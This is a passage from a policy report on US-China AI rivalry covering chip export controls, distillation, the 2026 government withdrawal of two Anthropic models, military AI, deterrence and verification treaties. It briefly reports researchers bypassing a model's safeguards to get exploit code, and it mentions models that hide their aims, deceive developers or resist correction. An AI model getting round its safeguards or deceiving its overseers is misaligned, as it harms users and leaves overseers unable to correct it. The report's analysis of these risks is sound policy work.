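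The main loosening of export controls came six weeks after Chhabra urged senators not to allow sales of chips like the H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) dropped the presumption of denial for the H200 and weaker chips that are already on sale in the United States. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that such sales help China develop better frontier models. But by November, China had ordered few H200s, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

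### Three ways around the controls

Smugglers send chips to China through other countries. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1,500 megawatts have ended up in China. By comparison, Epoch AI put the computing equipment in Colossus 2, then the largest operating AI data centre, at 946 megawatts in September 2026.

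Some of their evidence comes from public trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China. The figures differ because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it first ships them, so only China's figures count a server that travels through Malaysia as trade between the two. Servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests that many contained AI chips. Nanos and colleagues value this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

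The statistics are good evidence of a large indirect trade, but they do not identify individual chips or show which shipments were illegal. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published the 1.5-gigawatt estimate, based it partly on its own private data.

Chinese companies can also leave the chips abroad and use them over the internet. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models this way in Southeast Asia. American law regulated chip sales but, according to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, did not clearly cover renting the same computing power. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to change this, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

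BIS acted before the bill became law. In May 2026 it confirmed that exporters still needed a licence, as they had since 2023, to supply Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026). The requirement did not cover data centres that other owners rent to Chinese tenants. The administration disagreed internally about how strictly to regulate foreign sales of Nvidia's chips, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026), but in November it introduced a rule to stop companies from avoiding the controls by renting. BIS (2026) said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule.

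Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a foreign data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Computing power counts as significant at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 would reach the threshold. Leading AI systems use hundreds of thousands of chips. Linked data centres count as one, which makes it harder for a company to avoid the limit by dividing its work among several sites. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

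The rule also requires licences for sales to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. The commerce secretary judged that chips in these countries had a "higher-than-normal risk" of ending up elsewhere, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

The industry reacted within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had suspended related loans. But Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States itself and use them from abroad.

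Distillation requires access to a rival's model but not to its chips. A developer sends the model a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This saves much of the cost of research and of preparing training data. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill American models, and Google and OpenAI have also condemned the practice. A former ByteDance researcher described distillation as a shortcut that spared companies from building their own data pipelines.

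It is hard to know how much distillation has helped Chinese developers, because the American companies that complain about it compete with them. Distillation is better suited to catching up than to overtaking, because it copies the answers of an existing model. It needs a good deal of compute, so tighter chip controls could limit it too.

### How large the lead is

America's lead in chips is very large. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, which found that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. That percentage could fall even if Huawei increased its output, as long as Nvidia's output grew faster. The comparison leaves out chips from Google, Amazon, and Chinese companies other than Huawei.

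Such estimates are rough. Chhabra said in December 2025 that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best and that companies probably made about 100 times as many of them. Those figures imply an advantage of about 400 to one, while the later comparison of Huawei with Nvidia implies 25 to one. Chhabra counted all American-designed chips, not just Nvidia's, but this alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

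The largest data centres show a similar pattern. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Epoch AI (November 2026) estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity for such sites but not enough chips, and Huawei's best chips also do less work for the same amount of power.

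Huawei's chips are still useful for running finished models, which is generally easier than training new ones. DeepSeek said they were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026). Anthropic cites government and media reports that DeepSeek trained an earlier model on American chips it could not legally buy. If Chinese companies can serve their customers with Huawei chips, they can keep more of their Nvidia chips for training.

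The lead in models is much smaller. In August 2024, Werner put China about a year behind. In May 2026, Anthropic estimated that American models were "at least several months" ahead. The recent measures of open-weight models described earlier put the gap at three to four months in general and six to seven months in cybersecurity. These measures leave out unreleased models, so the full American lead is probably longer.

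Anthropic argues that China is only a few months behind, despite having much less computing power of its own, because Chinese laboratories evade export controls and distill American models. If so, better enforcement could extend the lead to one or two years. Anthropic also expects a compute advantage to grow over time, since a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments, discover better methods and use more copies of its AI as researchers.

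In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues that leads in AI are short because the technology spreads easily. He notes that the measured performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Werner adds that China can train strong models on older chips if it accepts more time and expense. On this view, tighter controls would make China's progress more expensive but would not delay it by years.

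The November rule will help settle this disagreement. If the gap between models widens over the next year or two, that would support Anthropic's explanation, but if it stays at three or four months despite strict enforcement, that would support Abiri's. The effect may take time to appear, because Chinese companies can keep using the chips they already have. A chip shortage could also leave China with excellent models but able to run fewer copies of them, which would matter a great deal if those copies were doing AI research.

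### When rivalry becomes an argument against regulation

In the 2013 race model, a longer lead lets the leader take more precautions, as long as hostility does not also grow. Anthropic makes a similar argument and adds that governments may hesitate to regulate if Chinese models are close behind. It also argues that a clear lead would give the United States more influence over safety in China.

Abiri doubts that governments will use a lead in this way. He calls the prevailing policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", giving up safety rules now to win and promising to write them later. The policy makes sense only if leads last, if regulation slows companies down considerably, and if the extra speed improves security more than the missing rules harm it. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. He argues that a lead of a few months soon disappears, while dangerous models remain available to everyone.

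Politicians and AI companies have cited competition or national security when opposing regulation or a pause. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI and Google both cited national security or competitiveness when they asked the federal government to override state AI laws. Amodei told senators in 2023 that an American pause would hand power to adversaries with different values. His argument is hard to reconcile with the hope that democracies could use a lead in AI to make time for safety work, because it would apply to almost any pause, however large the lead. By June 2026, Anthropic was willing to support a slowdown that laboratories in several countries could verify.

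Abiri sees a weaker version of the same pattern in China. In 2023 its government dropped a plan to require advance licences for all generative AI services but kept security assessments and strict rules on content. Chinese officials debate such decisions in private, so Abiri infers their motives from speeches and successive drafts.

Rivalry does not always prevent regulation. In 2025 supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that America would otherwise lose to China, but Congress did not enact the ban, and several states have since passed transparency rules. Abiri's claim that regulation often helps innovation is less certain for AI than for his main example, cars. Emission standards encouraged carmakers to develop a new kind of product, whereas a long safety test mostly delays the release of a finished one. That delay is a drawback, though it may be worthwhile.

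### When seeking a lead makes sense

Countries have two main alternatives to seeking a lead. They could develop AI cooperatively, under common rules, and use it early to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. Or they could agree to a moratorium on developing more powerful models until researchers know how to control them. The best choice depends largely on how soon advanced AI arrives and how hard alignment is.

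| Time until advanced AI | Alignment is fairly easy | Alignment is moderately hard | Alignment is very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 years | Seek a lead | Seek a lead or a moratorium | Moratorium |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperate | Cooperate, with strong institutions | Moratorium |
| More than 20 years | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate while research continues |

The table compares the three strategies as if all were achievable and there were no other reason to prefer one. Cooperation does best when there is time to write rules and build defences. A lead is more attractive when time is short and misuse is the main danger, because one careful project could keep dangerous systems out of circulation and build defences quickly. If alignment is very hard, a lead has no value, because the leader cannot control what it has built. Even with easier alignment, a moratorium could be best if AI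 were only a year or so away, because society would have no time to prepare for misuse.

Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, but people who agree on that date can still recommend opposite policies. Leopold Aschenbrenner thought researchers could probably solve alignment if the United States had enough of a lead, so he wanted it to win the AI race. MIRI's leaders want everyone to stop developing advanced AI because they think alignment is far too hard for current methods.

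Nobody knows how hard alignment is, so how easily a government can change strategy also matters. Countries that cooperate can later agree on stricter limits, or compete if cooperation fails. Moving from a race to cooperation is much harder, because rivals have learned to distrust each other and have invested heavily in winning. A moratorium is risky for a different reason, because if chips keep improving while it lasts, AI progress could be very fast when it ends.

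Export controls are compatible with all three strategies. A moratorium would also require governments to know who has large numbers of advanced chips and to keep such chips from anyone who broke the rules. But China has less reason to accept such a system if the United States has said it wants the same controls to stay ahead.

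## The home government as a party with its own aims

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, which it had spent years tightening against China, to make an American company withdraw its two most advanced models. Early AI safety strategy had mostly assumed that a developer's own government would be absent, neutral or an ally.

A government can deal with an AI developer in three roles. As a regulator, it sets rules for all developers to protect the public. As a customer, it buys models for its own use and wants few limits on how it uses them. As a controller, it decides who may have a particular model and when. If a model is exceptionally good at hacking, a regulator will worry about it, an intelligence agency will want to buy it, and a controller will want to keep it from foreigners. Between February and June 2026, Anthropic dealt with the US government in all three roles.

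### The executive order of June 2

The White House drafted an executive order on frontier models because of the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic withheld from the public in April. It postponed a May 21 signing ceremony out of concern for American competitiveness. The final version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

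The order Trump signed on June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage, would decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that would let developers give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", which may happen well before public release. The government would help choose these partners.

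The order barred the use of these provisions to create any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) regretted this in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, arguing that a workable oversight system would need the same elements but would have to be compulsory. The law professor J. Benton Heath responded to hopes for compulsory oversight in Just Security on June 8, arguing that the president could not have made the framework compulsory without a law to base it on and that the courts would quickly stop any attempt. The Commerce Department found a law to use four days later.

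### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and was only for approved organizations that defend computer systems. On June 12, Anthropic received a US government letter barring all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic employees and regardless of where they lived. The company explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it switched both models off for everyone because it could not check users' nationality.

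The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers had persuaded the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that all eight other models Anthropic tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could write the same code.

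Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, defended the order in Congress. According to S&P Global, he would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, and insisted that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for such assessments. But according to Anthropic, researchers from that centre tested Fable's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Unless the government had evidence it did not share, it is hard to see why a narrow weakness justified a worldwide ban.

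The legal basis was also weak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions that the letter relied on. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when a product might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. BIS had never used such a provision to restrict every foreigner in the world. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet, without receiving a copy, did not count as an export. Congress was still considering a bill to let BIS regulate remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought it did not yet have that power.

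An essay in the Harvard Law Review's online series considered a possible defence, that each answer from a model might itself be a controlled technology. It concluded that the letter did not fit this theory because the letter restricted the models and did not specify any answers. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

Anthropic and the government settled the matter by negotiation. On June 26 the Commerce Department let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Both models returned on July 1. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help with testing, and a significant amount of compute. Commerce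 Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to GovCon Wire.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26 but, at the government's request, offered it at first only to about 20 government-approved organizations. Sam Altman called this "bad news". In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objected to making this kind of process the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users. The administration agreed to a broad launch on July 8.

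In early August the White House finished the framework and described it to invited companies, but did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended the main meeting, and that the companies there agreed to the arrangement. People briefed on the framework told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026).

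The framework excludes all open models, including American ones. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said it "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models, because it depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. That explanation is reasonable, but it is odd that the government can delay an American model that runs only on its developer's computers and has no comparable procedure for a Chinese model that anyone can download.

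### Why critics call this licensing

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), by Adam Conner for the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, even though no single step does. The administration now sets the standard for frontier models, influences who gets them first and decides when the public may have them. Companies can refuse to take part, but what happened to Anthropic gives them a reason not to.

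Conner's political opponents reached similar conclusions. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) makes the same argument about the June executive order. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) denies that the administration is "in the business of picking winners and losers".

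Comparing the events of 2026 with the way governments approve aircraft shows what is missing:

| | Aircraft approval | Frontier models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A law that gives an agency this task | An executive order that disclaims licensing, and a new reading of export law |
| Safety standard | Published | A classified test and an unpublished framework |
| Who needs approval | Every manufacturer | Developers of some closed models |
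| Timing | Before the aircraft enters service | Three days after release for Fable 5; 12 days of limited access for GPT-5.6 |
| Appeal | Set procedures, then the courts | No published procedure |

The comparison also shows a weakness in Conner's argument. Anthropic released Fable 5 without needing permission, and the government stepped in afterwards, so in June the government had something closer to a veto than a licensing system. This may be worse for developers, because a licence applicant at least knows what to submit and when to expect an answer. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the intervention "the worst version" of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after the fact.

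Some critics suspect that the government was punishing Anthropic for an earlier quarrel. The suspicion is reasonable, but two weeks later the government also restricted OpenAI, which the Pentagon had recently chosen as a supplier. Alarm about hacking was therefore probably at least part of the reason. Conner himself accepts that another administration might have acted against Mythos in the same way.

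### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The earlier dispute was about what the military could do with Claude. Anthropic signed a defence contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Early in 2026, the Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to permit all lawful uses of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. It considered current models too unreliable to choose and attack targets with no person involved. The Pentagon argued that the law already limited what it could do and that a supplier should not add limits of its own.

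On February 27, after Anthropic let a deadline pass, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label intended for suppliers that a foreign enemy might use for spying or sabotage. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems a day later, according to the Center for American Progress. Anthropic went to court in March, and the two sides were still in court in August.

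The Pentagon disliked Anthropic's terms and went to another supplier within a day, as any customer can. It also declared Anthropic a security risk, which put pressure on other defence contractors to stop using Claude in a way an ordinary customer could not. Other developers could see that insisting on a safety restriction might bring a penalty far larger than losing one contract.

However, the government did not act as a single body. The administration that called Anthropic a risk reportedly also had the company's engineers helping the NSA with hacking operations by June. Agencies can therefore treat the same developer very differently.

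### Claude and the Maven targeting system

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, the day after Trump's order. American forces used Maven, a system from the data company Palantir that combines intelligence and helps officers select targets. Newsweek (November 2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

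The cause of that strike is disputed. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

Claude's role is even less certain. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, but this does not establish that Claude was involved with the school. In *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026), The Next Web reported that Dario Amodei did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. He added that a human makes the final decision.

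Amodei's uncertainty shows a serious problem with selling models for secret work. When an aircraft crashes, the manufacturer normally helps to investigate and can correct the design. Three months after the strike, Amodei could not say whether Anthropic's model had contributed to one of the war's worst known mistakes, so the company could not learn from it. His assurance about human decisions also leaves open how carefully people reviewed each target. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many officers can work at once, so this rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, but a person who has to approve targets quickly may do little more than accept the system's suggestions.

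### How safe is safe enough?

Khlaaf and West argued in 2025 that AI companies and safety organizations use the supposed race with China to justify weak safety standards for military AI. If falling behind would be a catastrophe, every month of testing looks dangerous, and a system that would otherwise seem too unreliable becomes acceptable.

Khlaaf and West add that companies have borrowed words such as "red-teaming" and "safety case" from older branches of engineering but use them for much looser checks. A buyer may then think a model has passed the kind of test required of an aircraft or a reactor.

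They also distinguish societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many people, from individual risk, the chance that a particular person dies in a given year. According to Chauncey Starr, the nuclear engineer whose work they draw on, democracies consider both, but armies and authoritarian governments give too much weight to societal risk because they are mainly concerned with preserving the state. A targeting system might shorten a war and still expose people who live near a wrongly identified building to a risk that no civilian regulator would allow.

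Defenders of military AI often argue that people make mistakes too, so a system that makes fewer than the average officer is an improvement. Khlaaf and West reject this standard because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. The defenders' argument seems stronger than Khlaaf and West allow when a person and a machine do exactly the same task. But the comparison also has to include how many targets each would select, because a system with half the error rate that selects ten times as many targets makes five times as many mistakes.

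The Pentagon dispute only partly fits Khlaaf and West's account. They had accused companies founded by people worried about AI safety of lowering standards, but Anthropic, one such company, asked for a stricter standard than its customer wanted. Their more basic complaint, that society should decide how much risk is acceptable, still applies. A company and a defence secretary argued over whether AI was reliable enough to kill without supervision, and Congress did not decide the question by law, though it could have.

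### A legal power to block dangerous models

The strongest reason to involve the state despite all this is that only the state can make a careless developer stop. A company's safety policy applies only to that company, which can rewrite it, and rivals can ignore a voluntary agreement.

Amodei proposed a legal power of this kind in June 2026. Developers would have to submit models above a certain level of compute to a qualified third party, which would test for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft. The testers could be government employees or private firms that the government authorizes and inspects.

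Under Amodei's proposal, the government could use this power only against those four dangers, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism. He also worried about how the state itself might use AI. An army of automated drones might carry out an unlawful order that soldiers would refuse, and AI could piece together every citizen's private life from information already available. He therefore wanted courts and legislators to retain oversight of autonomous weapons.

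Under such a law, the government could still have acted against Fable 5, because hacking is on the list. But it would have needed an outside assessment, and Anthropic complained that the June 12 letter did not give details of the concern. Anthropic still supported a power to block models after the government had used such a power against it, provided that the process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

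Its support looked weaker in October, when Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that safety advocates thought the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

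After June, Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved. Requiring an imminent catastrophe is harder to defend, because a model's danger may not become clear until long after its release. Someone who used the model to design a virus might need months to produce it, and a model hiding its aims would give as few signs as it could. A developer could also more easily choose a lenient evaluator if evaluators were unlicensed.

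Conner's proposal is less demanding. Congress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, but the government would have to disclose the action, courts could review it and Congress could overturn it. The government could respond quickly, but the official who ordered the restriction would not have the final say. These checks would still depend on judges and legislators understanding the technical evidence well enough to disagree with the security agencies.

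### What safety advocates gained and lost

Many people in the field had sought out security officials because they expected them to take catastrophic risks seriously. In one respect this worked. An administration that came to office opposed to AI regulation now tests some frontier models before release, and it has shown that it can take one off the market within hours. The Center for American Progress thought this might help in talks with China, since it proved that Washington was willing to restrain its own companies. The field cannot take all the credit, because Mythos would have attracted security agencies' attention anyway.

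But the agencies took up only part of the field's concerns. The June order calls for them to measure how well a model can hack, but not whether it deceives its developers or resists correction, which are the problems the field began with. A model could be dangerous in those ways and still fall below the threshold for a covered frontier model.

Secrecy is another drawback, because independent researchers cannot criticize a test they have never seen, and China cannot confirm that American rules are as strict as American officials say. It is also unclear whether the rules let developers share models with friendly governments, an issue that *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) raises. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the June 12 order barred all foreigners, with no exception for allied testers.

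The episode may also have made companies less willing to look for faults. Amazon's researchers did what safety advocates want outsiders to do, and their report led to the withdrawal of a product that Anthropic says had reached hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic responded well, by inviting more researchers to report weaknesses and by working with Amazon, Google and Microsoft on a common scale of severity. The scale would take into account how much a bypass adds to what other tools can already do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily it can be found. If governments adopted such a scale, developers would have a better idea of which findings might lead to a ban, and less reason to keep quiet about minor flaws.

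## Deterrence and verified agreements between rivals

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but neither trusts the other to keep a promise it cannot check. Rivals can restrain each other without trust, either by threatening to wreck each other's most dangerous projects or by agreeing on limits and inspecting each other's data centres.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that no great power would let a rival turn its lead in AI into lasting dominance. A threatened power would sabotage the rival's project, perhaps by hacking into a training run and spoiling it, and would damage the data centres if that failed. A state that expected such sabotage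 would have little to gain from seeking dominance. They called this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and thought the world was already approaching it.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, assume that states will be tempted to sabotage rivals' AI projects anyway, and want to turn that temptation into a stable system of deterrence. To do this, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states build data centres far from cities, let rivals see some of what happens inside them, and tell each other in advance how they would escalate.

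MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction more than its name suggests. Under mutual assured destruction, a country can wait to see whether its rival attacks, because enough of its own missiles would survive to strike back. Under MAIM, a country that waits too long may lose the ability to respond, so it has to act before its rival has attacked anyone, based on an estimate of what an AI system will soon be able to do. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is among those who doubt that threats of sabotage would deter states.

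Deterrence has an advantage over trying to stay ahead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that mutual threats slow both sides, whereas a country in a race tries to slow its rival while speeding up its own work.

### Seeing, disabling and threatening

For MAIM to work, rivals must be able to see a dangerous project, be able to disable it, and be believed when they threaten to do so.

Satellites can easily spot large data centres, but they cannot show how capable the models inside are. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal's inventors acknowledge. A better training method can improve models without any new construction, and developers may keep their strongest models to themselves, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the ones that found the cryptographic weaknesses.

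According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, the proposal assumes that rivals can watch for some level of AI progress and interrupt it, and that doing so would prevent smarter-than-human AI. That level is difficult to choose. States that agree to act only when AI can improve itself without human help may have just weeks to respond, but if they choose an earlier point, they must threaten force over work that looks like ordinary research.

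Sabotage may also fail to stop a project for long. If a hacker corrupts a training run, the developer loses only the work done since the last backup, and bombing a data centre does not destroy copies of the model elsewhere. *Against racing to AGI* argues that deterrence might slow AI progress but could not plausibly halt it permanently. In a comparable case, the United States and Israel reportedly used a cyberweapon, Stuxnet, to destroy many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, yet both countries still thought it necessary to bomb Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

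Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, but the United States and China can. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that it is hard to imagine either going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless, especially since many leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they might take that risk if a rival's AI systems were clearly going through an intelligence explosion, just as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The threat is therefore least believable early on, when there is time to negotiate, and most believable in a crisis, when leaders have to decide quickly and may be overwhelmed by AI-generated information.

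Escalation is the most serious objection to MAIM. Covert hacking does limited damage, and both governments can pretend it never happened. A missile strike on an American or Chinese data centre would be an open attack on a nuclear power. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects become very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence will depend on missiles alone. Better security at AI laboratories would then make MAIM more dangerous, even though almost everyone in the field wants that security to protect models from theft.

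A government can also try to give its rivals less reason to attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States might reduce the risk of a preventive war by making adversaries more confident that it would not use AI to trample them. In the 2013 race model's terms, this would lower enmity by making defeat less terrible. But rivals have little reason to believe a promise of restraint unless they can check it. Deterrence and agreements therefore both depend on verification, which means confirming what the other side is doing without having to trust it.

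### Safety research that rivals can share

Countries are more likely to accept a verification method if their own scientists helped to develop it, but working with a rival has risks. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, considered four of them. Joint research might advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, leak sensitive information, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They rated each risk for four areas of research:

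| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Leaks sensitive information | Creates openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure, such as computing clusters | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
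| Tests of what models can do | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification suits cooperation between rivals because it tests a specific claim and need not reveal anything else. For example, an inspector might check whether a developer trained a model on a particular dataset without needing to learn everything the developer used. Measuring how much compute went into a training run also does not improve the model. The main risks are that inspectors will learn about a data centre's equipment and security, and that one side will hide a way to fake compliance in the verification tools. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

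Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They are the safest area for rivals to cooperate in because they mostly record what both sides already know, though this may also limit their effect. Countries can still try to write standards that favour their own companies.

Testing is riskier because a good test has to draw out the most a model can do, and the same techniques can make the model more useful. Researchers found that telling a language model to think step by step improved its answers, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. A test of whether a model can help with biological weapons could also reveal what a government knows about them. The American agenda for the November 2026 talks focused on best practices for testing, so it combined a fairly safe activity with a more sensitive one.

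These ratings are judgements about typical projects, and Bucknall and colleagues did not weigh the risks against the specific benefits of each area. American and Chinese researchers already work together. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common country of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, although most of those papers have no foreign co-author.

### How the superpowers checked each other's weapons

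The closest precedent for joint research on verification comes from nuclear testing. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the treaty did not enter into force until 1990, largely because the United States doubted that anyone could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988 the two countries held a Joint Verification Experiment. Scientists from each took their instruments to the other's test site and measured an explosion there, which helped the governments agree on verification rules.

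Other Cold War arrangements limited what each side could learn. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of its permissive action links, which prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, inspectors could watch the gates of a former missile factory and weigh, or sometimes x-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a missile, but they could not enter the factory.

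Negotiators left underground explosions out of the 1963 test ban because other countries could not reliably detect them. Verification also did not keep governments in agreements they no longer wanted. The Open Skies Treaty let members fly over one another's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, but the United States left it in 2020 and Russia left a year later.

AI is harder to check than missiles in at least two ways. A trained model can leave a building over a cable or on a portable drive, whereas a missile has to go out through the factory gate. A data centre can also use the same chips to answer customers' questions and train a forbidden model on the same day. It helps that very few facilities can make advanced chips, as is also true of enriched uranium.

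### A draft treaty against superintelligence

In November 2025 MIRI's technical governance team published a complete draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It aims to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people continue to use existing AI. The team estimates that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by America and China alone would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. The two countries would therefore lead a coalition open to all countries and put pressure on those that stayed out.

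The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A technical body would run inspections and update the rules, but either country could veto its decisions.

The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs. It measures groups of chips by comparing them with Nvidia's H100.

| Activity | Rule | For comparison |
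|---|---|---|
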